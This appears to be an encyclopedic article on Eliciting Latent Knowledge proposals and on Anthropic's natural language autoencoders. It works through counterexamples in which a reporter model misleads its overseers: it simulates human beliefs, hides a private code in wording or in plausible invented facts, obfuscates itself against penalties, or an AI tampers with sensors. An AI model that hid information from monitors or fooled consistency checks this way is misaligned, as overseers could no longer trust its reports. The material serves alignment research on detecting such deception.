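The simplest free facts are unrelated to the reporter's other answers. The Alignment Research Center gave the example of what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A reporter could state whether each of 1,000 small craters there contains a boulder. If a person would think either answer equally likely for each crater, the reporter could transmit 1,000 bits without contradicting anything it had said about the vault.

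One fix is to stop asking about the moon, which the organisers agreed would handle the extreme case. Cunningham proposed training the AI to give a completely uninformative response to anything irrelevant to the task or not in comprehensible language, and thought this would partly solve the problem.

However, some of the questions that matter are also about free facts. Once a person suspects that someone has tampered with the camera, the footage no longer settles where the diamond is, who came into the room, what they did there, or whether there was any tampering. The owners can't drop these questions, because they built the reporter to answer them. A strict test of relevance might also exclude a dull-looking detail that is a step in an attack, since the people applying the test understand less than the predictor.

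Extra sensors would settle some of these facts, but perhaps not all. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano imagines an AI that has secretly built an army of tiny machines, which take apart the objects in the room and replace them with fakes that look the same from outside. If someone breaks an egg, the machines make the cracking sound and produce a yolk. Almost no experiment would show that the room's contents were fake. In a less fanciful version, the AI searches for sensors and tampers with any it finds.

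### Human concepts as storage

The design in Alex Turner's *Thinking Via A Human Imitator* has a related weakness, although it does not reward reconstruction directly. It would make an AI do part of its thinking inside a simulation of a human mind. An encoder translates the AI's state into the human's variables, the simulated human reasons for a while, and a decoder translates the result back. A useless encoding would waste that time and make the AI's predictions worse, so training should favour an encoding that lets the simulated human understand what is going on.

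Turner credits Leo Gao with the objection that the encoder could work out what a person would believe, set the variables that determine the answers to match, and use all the remaining variables to store its own unfinished work for the decoder. The encoder would then be using the human's concepts as memory. Turner thought it 90% likely that every simple design of this kind has a counterexample.

The Alignment Research Center raised a similar objection to contest entries in which the predictor uses a model of human reasoning for some of its work. The reporter might describe a room with a computer in the corner, running a calculation whose result is important to what happens next. The model of human reasoning would have to carry out the calculation to make its prediction. If the predictor needed the result, describing the computer would be useful even if the room didn't contain one.

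### What the harder counterexample assumes

A code made of believable worlds is a threat only if the two models can use it with a feasible amount of computation. The reporter has to find a world that fits the footage, passes the checks and encodes the right message, and the reconstructor has to recover that message. They can't search every possible world, because 100 open yes-or-no facts already allow about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. The Alignment Research Center accepted that there might be no tractable way to use such a code in general, and relied on it being possible in some cases.

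A good human simulator can estimate how likely a person would think each fact is, given the footage and the answers so far. The reporter could go through the facts one at a time, using the next piece of its message to choose each answer with the probability a person would assign it. A hundred facts would take a hundred rounds of inference. This is arithmetic coding, a standard data compression method, run in reverse. Decoding can be even easier if the reporter puts its message only into facts that a person would consider equally likely to be true or false.

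Encoding the state this way would be harder if the facts constrained one another tightly, like the entries in a crossword. An early choice that looked harmless could then make the story impossible to complete many answers later, and the reporter would have to go back and try again. An honest reporter doesn't have this problem, because the real world is already consistent. How much protection this gives depends on how tightly people's beliefs about a scene are connected, and on how many loosely connected facts the reporter can still use to encode the state.

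The prizes in this category depended on this further assumption. The organisers took for granted that a reporter could encode the state through channels such as wording and arbitrary answers, so a proposal that left those channels open could receive only an honourable mention. A proposal could still win a prize if its only weakness was that the reporter could encode the state in descriptions of believable worlds.

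Ruling out the counterexample would take much more, because Christiano puts the burden of proof on the builder. The builder would have to show that any dishonest reporter that scores as well as an honest one under the reconstruction reward needs a more complex program, or more computation, than direct translation does.

That is difficult because the resources the translator needs can keep growing with the predictor, while those the code needs depend mostly on the human's beliefs and the number of questions. The builder would need consistency checks that become harder to pass with false answers as the predictor grows, without becoming equally hard to pass with true ones.

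### Training several reporters

A private code works only if both models have learned it. Cunningham therefore proposed training several AIs with somewhat different starting values and data. He expected them all to use human language in its normal sense but to differ in the choices that normal usage leaves open. He compared them to two image compressors that compress along similar dimensions but end up with quite different internal codes. A 5-bit code has 32 messages, which can be assigned to 32 meanings in 32! (about 2.6 × 10<sup>35</sup>) ways, so two systems trained separately are unlikely to match by chance.

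Ideally, he would keep only the information that both systems encode in the same way, but he had no clear idea how to do this. A crude version would ask two reporters the same questions and keep only the answers they agree on. If the reporters used the five uncheckable questions for codes unrelated to each other, they would agree on all five in only about 1 scene in 32. But if both answered the main question as human simulators, they would agree that the diamond is safe, and this false answer would be kept.

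The Alignment Research Center made a similar objection to entrants who wanted to train many reporters and select those that agreed with the rest. Agreement can help only if some of the reporters are already direct translators, and getting even one would solve most of the problem. If training is more likely to produce certain human simulators than direct translators, selecting for agreement tends to help those simulators more than the translators.

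This objection is weaker when agreement is combined with the reconstruction reward. Suppose a filter removed everything that two reporters did not encode in the same way. In the earlier example, two human simulators would then give the reconstructor 0 bits and two honest reporters would give it about 3.2, so honest reporters would again score highest. The hard part is building a filter that keeps working while the reporters train against it.

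Cunningham's more practical suggestion was to have one AI write a note during training and another decode it and continue from there. The second AI would understand the note's ordinary meaning but not anything in the first AI's private code. With a reconstruction reward, this would mean sending each reporter's answers to a reconstructor that had trained with a different reporter.

Cunningham conceded that the AIs would eventually converge on a shared code. Every exchange gives the second AI a reason to learn the first one's conventions, and gives the first a reason to use conventions the second knows. Once they all share a code, it can carry as much hidden information as a code between a single pair, so exchanging notes no longer helps. Cunningham still expected the exchanges to reduce the amount of hidden information significantly. Ordinary language has an early advantage because every system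 learns it from human examples, but that advantage may last only for part of training.

Developers could avoid teaching the systems a common code by training each reporter-reconstructor pair separately and swapping answers between pairs only afterwards, as a test. A large drop in reconstruction accuracy would suggest that a reporter had relied on a private code. Using the result as a reward would bring back the pressure to converge on a common code. The test could also miss a code that separate pairs had found independently. Reporters that read the same predictor, or start from the same pretrained model, might all use their first uncheckable answer to encode whichever activation varies most, and each reconstructor could then decode the other reporters' answers.

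## Compressing the predictor's state, or the predictor itself

With the reconstruction reward, the reporter reads the whole latent state, including everything it needs to work out what a person will believe. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant listed only as "P", won prizes in the 2022 contest for proposing to remove that information first. In their approach, another model, the **compressor**, reads the latent state and writes a short code, and the reporter has to answer from that code alone.

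An earlier idea, from the 2021 report that introduced ELK, is to compress the predictor itself. It favours reporters that make the predictor easier to describe, on the theory that an accurate reporter reveals a lot about the predictor, as an accurate dictionary does about a language.

### A code without the footage

The human simulator needs the recorded and predicted footage, but the direct translator needs only the variables that represent where things are. If a code kept those variables and dropped the footage, the direct translator could still answer questions, but the human simulator would have to guess. The Alignment Research Center hoped that honest answers would still score well, and that uncertainty about people's beliefs would make other strategies harder.

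Other entrants tried to get the same effect by restricting which activations the reporter may read. In one design, a reconstructor receives the activations that the reporter uses, and the reporter loses reward if the reconstructor can predict parts of the footage from them. This fails if the reporter can choose its activations scene by scene, because in some scenes it takes fewer activations to determine what a person will believe than to determine what is true. Fixing the choice in advance also fails, because a predictor might keep a list of claims about the world in some internal language, with the claim about the diamond in a different place each time. A compressor can combine and rewrite activations, so nobody has to decide which ones to keep.

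The Center calls the code Z and the set of questions it must answer S. (The lower-case z is still the latent state.) It described two versions in words. As losses, they could take these forms, where r(y | x, Z) is the probability that the reporter gives to the labelled answer y when the question is x:

Smallest code: Loss = −E[log r(y | x, Z)] + β E[length of Z in bits]

Least footage: Loss = −E[log r(y | x, Z)] + γ E[log g(o | Z)]

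In the second version, g(o | Z) is the probability that a reconstructor assigns to the true observations o given the code Z. Training adjusts the reconstructor to raise this probability and the compressor to lower it. The weights β and γ set how much each penalty counts.

Training now pushes the reconstructor's score down, whereas the reconstruction reward pushed it up, and this weakens what the score can guarantee. The score is still a lower bound on the information in the code, this time about the footage. A high score therefore guarantees that the information is there, but the code can still contain it when the score is low. The compressor might store the footage in a scrambled form that the reporter learns to read and the reconstructor does not.

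Even a perfect compressor would have to keep some information about the footage. If S includes "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", a "yes" makes it more likely that the camera will show a diamond.

### The shortest code stores what people believe

The compressor reads the whole latent state, so it can do the human simulation itself and pass on only the results. The Center's counterexample is a compressor that works like this:

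1. From the predicted footage, it works out how likely a person would think each possible state of the world.
2. It groups together the worlds that give the same answers to every question in S, and adds up their probabilities.
3. It encodes the groups as efficiently as possible, with short codes for the likely ones. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a group with probability p.

Suppose S contains only the question "Is the diamond there?", and people expect the answer to be "yes" in 99 scenes out of 100. "Yes" then takes −log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.01 bits and "no" takes −log₂ 0.01 ≈ 6.64 bits. A code can reach such fractions of a bit on average by encoding many answers together. If people believe the answer is "yes" in 99% of scenes, storing their beliefs takes about 0.08 bits per scene, compared with 1 bit for a code that treats both answers as equally likely.

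An honest compressor can also use short codes for common answers, so this saving doesn't favour dishonesty by itself. The dishonest compressor's advantage comes from hidden tampering. Suppose that in every 100 scenes, people can see one theft and five more happen behind a screen. People believe the diamond is there in 99 scenes, but it is there in only 94.

| What the code stores | Average cost per scene (bits) |
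|---|---|
| What people believe, with code lengths that fit their expectations | 0.08 |
| The truth, with code lengths that fit how often thefts really happen | 0.33 |
| The truth, with code lengths that fit people's expectations | 0.41 |
| Either one, with no assumption about which answer is likelier | 1 |

The length penalty is therefore about four times as large for the truth as for the belief. It penalizes the compressor for distinguishing a hidden theft from a safe diamond, whereas the reconstruction reward favored reporter answers that made this distinction. The labels don't offset the penalty, because people can't label the hidden thefts correctly.

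A reporter that reads the beliefs from this code makes the same mistakes as a human simulator, although it does no simulation itself. The Center thought the code would be substantially better, by the proposal's standards, than any code that supports direct translation. This code can leave out everything in the latent state that has no meaning for people, while a reporter that translates the predictor's variables needs the compressor to keep them.

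In this example, honest answers do a little better under the version that penalises information about the footage. People's beliefs depend entirely on the footage, so all 0.08 bits count as information about it. The true answers carry only about 0.04 bits about whether the footage shows a theft, because five of the six thefts leave no trace on camera. But a compressor could get the same score by storing "no" at random in 5 of every 99 unlabelled scenes that look safe. These false alarms would be unrelated to the real thefts, and would reveal no more about the footage than the true answers do. Like the rewards for varied answers, this version doesn't distinguish honest answers from random ones that occur equally often.

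### Whether a compressor could find such a code

The Alignment Research Center was unsure that anyone could compute the ideal code in practice. The most naive method lists every possible world to find the probability of each set of answers, which is infeasible for any realistic scene. The proposal therefore seems to make a bad reporter's job harder. If the ideal code can't be computed, the outcome depends on which practical approximation is best, and that might be direct translation.

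Some settings allow approximations that take less computation. With arithmetic coding, the compressor needs only the probability that a person would give to each answer in light of the earlier ones. These probabilities are easy to compute when the questions are largely unrelated. When many hidden facts affect several answers at once, computing each probability may again require adding up a huge number of possible worlds. The Center treated the existence of an efficient method as a further pessimistic assumption about the world, which is why these proposals qualified for prizes.

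In practice, it expected the best compressor to use something like direct translation in some places and something closer to human imitation in others. The compressor would plausibly translate where the predictor's variables are close to human concepts and imitate where they are not. The owners would then get human errors in the cases where they most needed the predictor's knowledge, and those answers would look the same as the honest ones.

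### Using the reporter to describe the predictor

The 2021 proposal starts from the fact that a direct translator depends on details of one particular predictor. For example, it might check whether the 38th and 187th variables in the predictor's Bayes net are equal to tell whether there is a diamond in the room. If someone changed what those variables represent, its answers would become gibberish. A human simulator reads only the variables that represent the video, so its answers would remain plausible after almost any change to the other variables.

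Christiano and colleagues therefore suggested penalising the logarithm of the number of predictors that a reporter works well with, alongside the usual penalty on complexity or computation time. A reporter "works well" with a predictor, roughly, if its answers look plausible to a person who sees the predictions.

The logarithm converts the number of consistent predictors into the number of bits needed to identify one of them. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe a predictor, so there are 2<sup>1,000</sup> possible predictors. If only 8 of them give consistent answers when paired with a certain reporter, then someone who has the reporter needs only log₂ 8 = 3 more bits to identify the predictor, which is 997 fewer than they would need without it.

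Now suppose that the direct translator takes 500 bits to describe and the human simulator takes 200, but that the human simulator works with 2<sup>600</sup> predictors.

| Reporter | Length of the reporter (bits) | Further bits needed to identify the predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 500 | 3 | 503 |
| Human simulator | 200 | 600 | 800 |

A penalty on complexity alone would favour the human simulator by 300 bits. With the penalty for working with many predictors (the **specificity penalty**), the direct translator is ahead by 297 bits. Its extra parameters do what Christiano and colleagues call "double duty", because they define the reporter and also help to define the predictor.

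The 2021 report states that the specificity penalty and the complexity penalty must have equal weight. The bit counts suggest a reason. If a bit of specificity lowered the total penalty by more than a bit of complexity raised it, a reporter could lower its total penalty by copying parts of the predictor's description into its own parameters, even if they had nothing to do with answering questions. If a bit of specificity lowered the total penalty by less, the direct translator would not fully offset the complexity penalty for its dictionary.

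### Estimating the number of predictors

Nobody can count all the predictors that work with a reporter, so the algorithm measures how far it can simplify the predictor before the reporter stops working. The published pseudocode amounts to these steps:

1. Take some real footage and a planned sequence of actions. A candidate predictor with parameters θ produces a latent state from them, and then uses that state to generate the later footage.
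2. A person asks a question about the footage, and the reporter answers it from the latent state.
3. The person scores how bad the answer looks. Call the average score D(θ).
4. Add the squared size of the parameters, which stands in for complexity: L(θ) = D(θ) + ‖θ‖².
5. Start from the real predictor's parameters, θ<sub>p</sub>, and use gradient descent to find alternative parameters, θ<sub>a</sub>, that make L as small as possible.
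6. Penalise the reporter, whose own parameters are θ<sub>r</sub>, by

L(θ<sub>p</sub>) − L(θ<sub>a</sub>) + ‖θ<sub>r</sub>‖².

The difference between the first two terms is how much more complex the real predictor is than the simplest predictor consistent with the reporter. In the 1,000-bit example, if L measured bits exactly, the simplest predictor consistent with the direct translator would take 997 bits, a difference of 3. The simplest one consistent with the human simulator would take 400 bits, a difference of 600.

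Step 5 is a complete training run, repeated every time the pseudocode evaluates the penalty. To save computation, Christiano and colleagues would train the alternative predictor in parallel with the real one and reuse it from step to step. They noted that the penalty also needs this to work, because otherwise a reporter could lower its penalty by making the search for an alternative too hard. A failed search looks the same as there being no simpler predictor. They thought a real version would have to examine how much the reporter compresses each small step of the predictor's training, instead of the finished predictor.

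The consistency test in steps 1 to 3 is also too easy to pass. The simplest consistent predictor predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will ever happen. It generates only uneventful footage, which either kind of reporter can describe plausibly. The search would then find nearly the same trivial alternative for both reporters, so the penalty would not distinguish between them.

The proposed fix is to test conditional probabilities as well. For example, people believe that a block that is in one place now will probably be there a moment later, and the predictor and reporter together should reproduce that belief. The trivial predictor fails such tests because it gives far too low a probability to almost every event. Christiano and colleagues had no general recipe for these tests. The tests must allow for mistakes in people's beliefs without becoming so loose that everything passes.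 They set this problem aside because they did not think it was the proposal's main obstacle.

### A reporter that recognises its own predictor

The main counterexample is a human simulator that stores a description of the predictor it expects and checks before each answer whether it is reading from that predictor. If so, it answers as a person would, and otherwise it answers with nonsense. It works with exactly one predictor, so its specificity penalty is log₂ 1 = 0, the lowest possible.

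The check takes very little computation. One random spot check before each question would make some answers inconsistent whenever the predictor differed from the expected one. A few such checks could easily make the bad reporter more sensitive to the predictor's details than the direct translator is.

The main obstacle for the human simulator is the memory needed to store the predictor. In the example above, storing it would add 1,000 bits to the human simulator's 200, and the total of 1,200 is much worse than the direct translator's 503. But if the predictor took only 100 bits to describe and the two reporters kept their lengths, the human simulator would total 300 bits and the direct translator at least 500.

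With equal weights, the bad reporter would win in this case even without the check. There are only 2<sup>100</sup> possible predictors, so the plain human simulator's total can't exceed 300 bits either. No reporter can save more bits than the predictor contains, so the penalty can't favour the direct translator if the direct translator is longer than the human simulator by more than the length of the whole predictor.

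A predictor that applies the same parameters over and over can be simple to describe and still be enormous when it runs. In the Game of Life, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. That rule is the same length for a grid of any size, but the patterns of cells that the direct translator has to store can be as large as the breaker likes.

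A realistic predictor also needs a description of how the world is likely to be arranged at the start. A model of atoms would have to assign much higher probability to some arrangements, such as the people in the room, than to others, and this description would include all of the model's information about human psychology. It can't be short, so perhaps no predictor is as simple as the counterexample requires.

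Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would fix the proposal. Both reporters fully determine how a person answers questions, so they save the same number of bits on the part of the predictor that describes people. The direct translator still has to save enough bits on the rest of the predictor to make up for its extra length. The predictor might also start from simpler conditions that lead to people, for example through evolution. Christiano and colleagues did not consider the question completely settled. They thought the penalty had significant promise when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they took to be the typical case.

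### Hiding the check

Deleting the check from the reporter with a memory leaves an ordinary human simulator that works with many predictors. Two contest entries therefore proposed penalising reporters that are easy to transform into ones that work with many predictors, even if they don't already do so themselves.

The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could be **obfuscated**, meaning that its parts are too entangled for anyone to separate or reuse. Removing the check would then be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch. The Center's extreme example was indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method that would make it impossible to do essentially anything with a program except run it. The Center noted that researchers widely consider this method plausible, but that much simpler kinds of entanglement would defeat the entries.

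Obfuscation makes a program longer and slower, so this counterexample works only if the human simulator is so much simpler than the direct translator that it keeps its advantage even after obfuscation. An obfuscated reporter would then score well, but the argument doesn't show that gradient descent would find one. Training might partly obfuscate the reporter by accident, since it gives a network no reason to keep the check and the simulation in separate parts. The Center gave these two entries honourable mentions at most.

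### Other ways to save bits

The specificity algorithm closely resembles one that Christiano proposed earlier in 2021. That algorithm trains a model with two outputs, one meant to answer honestly and one that predicts what a person would say. It fixes part of the model first, then fills in the rest, including the facts about how people behave, on the condition that the two outputs agree on the training questions. Requiring agreement rules out most ways of filling in those facts, and Christiano hoped this would save as many bits as it takes to specify the honest output.

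*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up written with Christiano's help, looks for ways to exploit this kind of saving. The most serious problem is that agreement with honest answers is only one of many conditions that could be built into a model. The condition could instead be that the model's picture of the world correctly predicts one part of each training input from another. This condition is short to state, and it rules out nearly every inaccurate picture of the world, including inaccurate pictures of how people use language. Once it is built in, requiring honest answers as well may save very little more, in which case the honest output adds more to the length of the model's description than it saves.

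The follow-up tries to repair this by checking the condition on all possible inputs instead of only the training data, so that a model can't exploit facts about that data. But people don't understand every possible input, so the repaired version requires agreement only where the person in the model would understand the question. A model can then satisfy the condition by filling in a person who understands nothing, or a human with "rocks for brains", as the follow-up puts it. The follow-up describes this problem as basically fatal to the repaired version.

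The first of these attacks could reduce the memory needed for the counterexample to the specificity penalty. A bad reporter would not need to store its predictor if it could apply a short test that only accurate predictors pass, and answer with nonsense whenever the test failed. It would then need only enough memory to store the test, which might be short even if the predictor's description is very long. Whether a suitable test exists depends on what the reporter can learn from the latent state alone.

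*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* raises a different doubt, about whether the honest translation can recover its cost at all. It compares two ways to answer a question q after observing ω:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

In the first, s is a possible course of events described in human terms, O(s) is what the camera would record if it happened, and P gives the probabilities a person would assign. The function Answer puts the result into words. The second does the same inference with the AI's own terms and probabilities, marked with primes, then translates the result into human terms with a map, c.

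An AI that answers in the first way has to contain the human's model of the world, but it may save bits by requiring that model to agree with its own about what the camera usually shows. An AI that answers in the second way has to contain c instead. The post suggests that the human's model may take fewer bits than c. If people arrived at their model by looking for simple explanations that predict well, a learning process that also favours simple models can specify it in few bits. There is no similar reason for the map between two unrelated models to be simple.

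The post is tentative about this argument. It says the map might save at least as much as it adds, because knowing the AI's model and how it translates into human terms already reveals most of the human's model. It recommends working through specific examples to find out whether the problem is real.

### Compressing the reporter as well

The specificity penalty fails when the predictor is simple and the translation is long. Christiano and colleagues suggested that it should be possible to shorten the translation too in that case. Training would optimise one part of the reporter directly and fill in the rest with whatever makes the reporter's answers consistent.

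Suppose a predictor represents the world as quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. A full translator would have to specify which arrangements of quarks are diamonds. A compressed one could specify only that a diamond is some arrangement of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle. A search would then look for an arrangement that fits. Similarly, in the Game of Life, the translator could describe a glider as a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally, instead of storing the pattern, and a search through small patterns would find it.

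This could make the direct translator shorter than the human simulator, which has to contain everything people know about diamonds. A few facts may be enough to pick out the right arrangement. If that arrangement also behaves in the other ways people expect diamonds to behave, that is evidence that the search found the right thing. Combined with the specificity penalty, this approach might bring the total length of the predictor and the direct translator below that of the predictor and the human simulator.

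It is hard to specify which functions of the predictor's variables the search may consider. If it can use any function, it can choose one that works out what the camera will show and then what a person would conclude, which is the human simulator again. The reporter therefore needs a short description of a family of functions that includes the honest translation and excludes human simulation. Training could look for such a family instead of a person designing it by hand. But Christiano and colleagues did not know whether one exists, and thought that leaving the problem to machine learning gave little reassurance that it has a solution.

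They still included the specificity penalty in what they would do if given a powerful AI with little time to prepare. They would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties, including specificity, complexity and speed together, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter flagged it for tampering. No single penalty has to work every time, as long as at least one reporter detects each problem. This fails if training rewards any reporter for flagging plans or for disagreeing with the others, because a flag would then no longer be a sign that something was wrong.

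## Language models trained to describe activations so that they can be reconstructed

The builder and the breaker argued about the reconstruction reward in theory. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published the **natural language autoencoder** (NLA), a system trained on nearly the same objective. It takes activations from a target model, which corresponds to the predictor and doesn't change during training. A second language model, the **verbalizer**, turns each activation into text, and a third, the **reconstructor**, turns the text back into an activation. In its plain-language announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

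### One training step

A language model splits text into **tokens** (words or pieces of words), turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers that revise them. An NLA handles one list at a time, the activation at a single token after a single layer. For the Claude models, this layer was two-thirds of the way through the stack. Each training step goes like this:

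1. The target reads a passage, and the trainers record its activation h at one token, rescaled to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector. A placeholder token marks the vector's position, and h, multiplied by a constant, replaces the placeholder's embedding.
3. The verbalizer samples several descriptions of h. Call any one of them t.
4. The reconstructor reads t inside another fixed prompt. It has the same layers as the target, up to the one that h came from, followed by a learned linear map. Its output at the last token is the estimate R(t).
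5. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that led to smaller errors.
6. One step of ordinary regression moves the reconstructor's estimates closer to h.

Both updates reduce the same loss, the average squared error over activations and sampled descriptions:

L = E‖h − R(t)‖²

This is the squared-distance version of the 2022 reward, so lowering L raises a lower bound on the information the text carries about the activation.

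The two models need different updates because the text between them consists of separate words. A tiny change to the reconstructor's parameters changes its estimate by a tiny amount, so calculus can show which changes reduce the error. Changing the verbalizer's parameters slightly only changes how likely each description is, so training has to sample several descriptions and compare them. Suppose four descriptions of one activation have squared errors of 0.20, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.30. The method used for the open models subtracts the average error, 0.25, divides by the standard deviation, about 0.036, and reverses the sign so that lower errors get higher scores. The scores are +1.39, +0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. Training then makes the verbalizer more likely to write the first description and less likely to write the last, regardless of whether either is true.

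Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compute the verbalizer's reward from the logarithm of the reconstruction error. They introduced the logarithm to limit the effect of a few very large errors, which no longer arise now that they rescale every activation. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training converged more slowly, but the descriptions were better written at the same reconstruction accuracy.

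*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains why the reconstructor needs the linear map in step 4. The reconstructor's activation comes from reading a description inside a prompt, whereas h comes from reading the original passage, so the two lie in different regions of the same space. The map carries the first region onto the second.

### Keeping the text readable

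The loss puts no value on legibility, so two other parts of the method have to keep the descriptions in ordinary English.

A **warm start** is a round of supervised training before the reconstruction training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried starting from plain copies of the target, but the verbalizer had never been given a mid-network activation in place of an embedding, so it wrote nonsense. Some of these early runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. For the warm start, the researchers cut passages off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one. The verbalizer learned to write the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to estimate the activation from the summary.

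Claude was instructed to name the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next, ending with one about the last token. One passage describes the arrest of Korean officials in 1519 and breaks off partway through the word "Joseon". In its summary, Claude notes that the dynasty's name needs completing, the style is that of a formal chronicle, and an account of a cabinet meeting should follow.

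The format of these summaries persists through the later training. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, note that the NLAs on the Neuronpedia website produce three paragraphs, two about the wider context and one about the token. The content of the summaries may persist too. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt leads Claude towards a certain kind of answer and builds unknown biases into the descriptions. They used mostly ordinary text instead of chats, reasoning that it contains no assistant character whose thoughts Claude might try to guess.

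In the SmartVault example, Claude would be the person watching the footage. It sees the passage but never the activation, so its summary can only be an inference from the passage about what the target is likely to be computing. A verbalizer that learned only to reproduce such summaries would be close to a human simulator, with Claude as the human. Anything in the verbalizer's descriptions that an observer would miss has to come from the reconstruction training.

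The other safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the warm start. At each token, it compares the verbalizer's probabilities for the next word with those it had before reconstruction training began. If V is the current verbalizer, V₀ the warm-started one and κ the weight of the penalty, training maximises

−E‖h − R(t)‖² − κ KL(V ‖ V₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed the same recipe on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with κ set to 0.01.

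Garbled text incurs a large penalty because V₀ would almost never write it. A code in ordinary-looking sentences incurs a much smaller one. Suppose V₀ would use any of eight wordings equally often. A verbalizer that chooses among them according to the activation adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits of divergence. Choosing among eight equally likely claims would add the same amount, so the penalty does not favour putting information into the meaning over putting it into the wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough training would probably produce hidden codes, although they have not observed this in their runs.

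### Reconstruction scores

The usual measure of an NLA's accuracy is the **fraction of variance explained** (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from always guessing the average. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1. If the denominator is 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reconstruction training then raises it roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and these reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

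A score in that range is less impressive than it seems, because much of an activation depends on the last few words of the passage. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each passage, without a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents. FVE is also a poor way to compare NLAs across target models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout training, but it did best on four of the five tests of how informative the descriptions were.

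### Length limits and cost

An easy way to reconstruct an activation would be to copy out the whole passage and run the target's first layers on it again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this by keeping descriptions under 500 tokens and using activations from passages longer than that. Bazzani and Mossing allow descriptions of up to 150 tokens for passages of up to 300. Verbalizers can't copy everything under these limits, but they can still copy the part that matters most, and they do sometimes quote sentences word for word.

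Training takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, Google's open model with 27 billion parameters, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 processors each. That is 576 processor-hours, not counting the warm start.

Using a trained NLA also takes a lot of computation, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. A 10,000-token transcript would need about 5 million tokens of description, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of anything longer. Researchers therefore have to choose which tokens to examine. Neuronpedia's public service allows each user 120 requests an hour, each for up to 16 tokens, which gives a maximum of 1,920 descriptions an hour.

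Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the number of descriptions needed by training an NLA to describe and reconstruct the average of a window of up to 256 neighbouring activations. With windows of 256, 40 descriptions would cover the 10,000-token transcript. Averaging preserves information present throughout the window but dilutes anything that appears at only one token, so the best window size depends on what the researcher is looking for.

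### Earlier and parallel designs

Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the original version of the method as a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had independently proposed a similar architecture, the Consistency Lens, in 2023. Roger later advised the NLA project in its early stages.

Slava Chalnev also independently arrived at nearly the same design, called **Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles**. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, it too has a verbalizer and a reconstructor, a supervised warm start, and reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift. The main difference is the warm start, in which Chalnev's verbalizer learned from about 50,000 examples of answering questions about activations and predicting nearby tokens, rather than from summaries like those Claude wrote for the NLAs. It then trained for 4,000 steps on activations from the middle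 layer of Qwen3-8B, with four candidate descriptions for each activation.

Chalnev tested whether the descriptions were specific enough to identify their activations. In a set of 1,000 activations, the reconstructor's estimate from a description was closer to the right activation than to any of the others 95.7% of the time. But the descriptions often got details wrong. For a passage about Alice giving away apples, the verbalizer wrote about Sarah and marbles. A description can therefore identify an activation without accurately describing the passage it came from.

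### Activation oracles

Another way to train a model to read activations is to ask it questions whose answers the trainers already know. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, published in December of that year, did this with about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Questions about hidden instructions.** The target holds a conversation under an instruction such as "act like a pirate". The oracle gets activations from the conversation and has to answer questions about how the assistant behaves. A model that can see the instruction writes the correct answers.
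- **Yes-or-no questions about a text.** These come from seven existing datasets and include whether a review is positive and whether a statement is true.
- **Prediction of nearby text.** The oracle has to produce between 1 and 20 of the tokens that came before or after the activations. Any text can supply such examples, so they need no labels.

The oracle reads an activation v through a placeholder token, much as a verbalizer does, but training adds the activation to the placeholder's own state h after the first layer instead of replacing its embedding:

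h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The second term has the same length as h, so activations from different layers enter at the same scale. The prompt also includes the question and the number of the layer v came from.

This method takes much less compute than reconstruction training. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 hours on one H100 for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on the related H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. Reconstruction training took 576 hours for the Gemma model, which is less than half the size of the Llama model.

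However, the method has the original ELK problem. The trainers know the answers only where they can work them out from the text or the instruction, and must hope that the oracle generalises honestly to everything else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard this dependence as the main limit of supervised methods, and the NLA is their attempt to avoid it.

Anthropic's summary of the oracle work adds two limitations. An oracle does not bring up things that nobody asked about, and it may draw conclusions that the target never drew. For example, the target might represent several clues that a user is Irish without combining them into that guess, and the oracle could combine them and report the guess as the target's. NLAs avoid the first problem because they need no question, but a verbalizer can also infer things that the activation does not contain.

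### Comparison with the 2022 proposal

The NLA keeps the core of the reconstruction reward but differs in most of the surrounding choices:

| | Reconstruction reward of 2022 | Natural language autoencoder |
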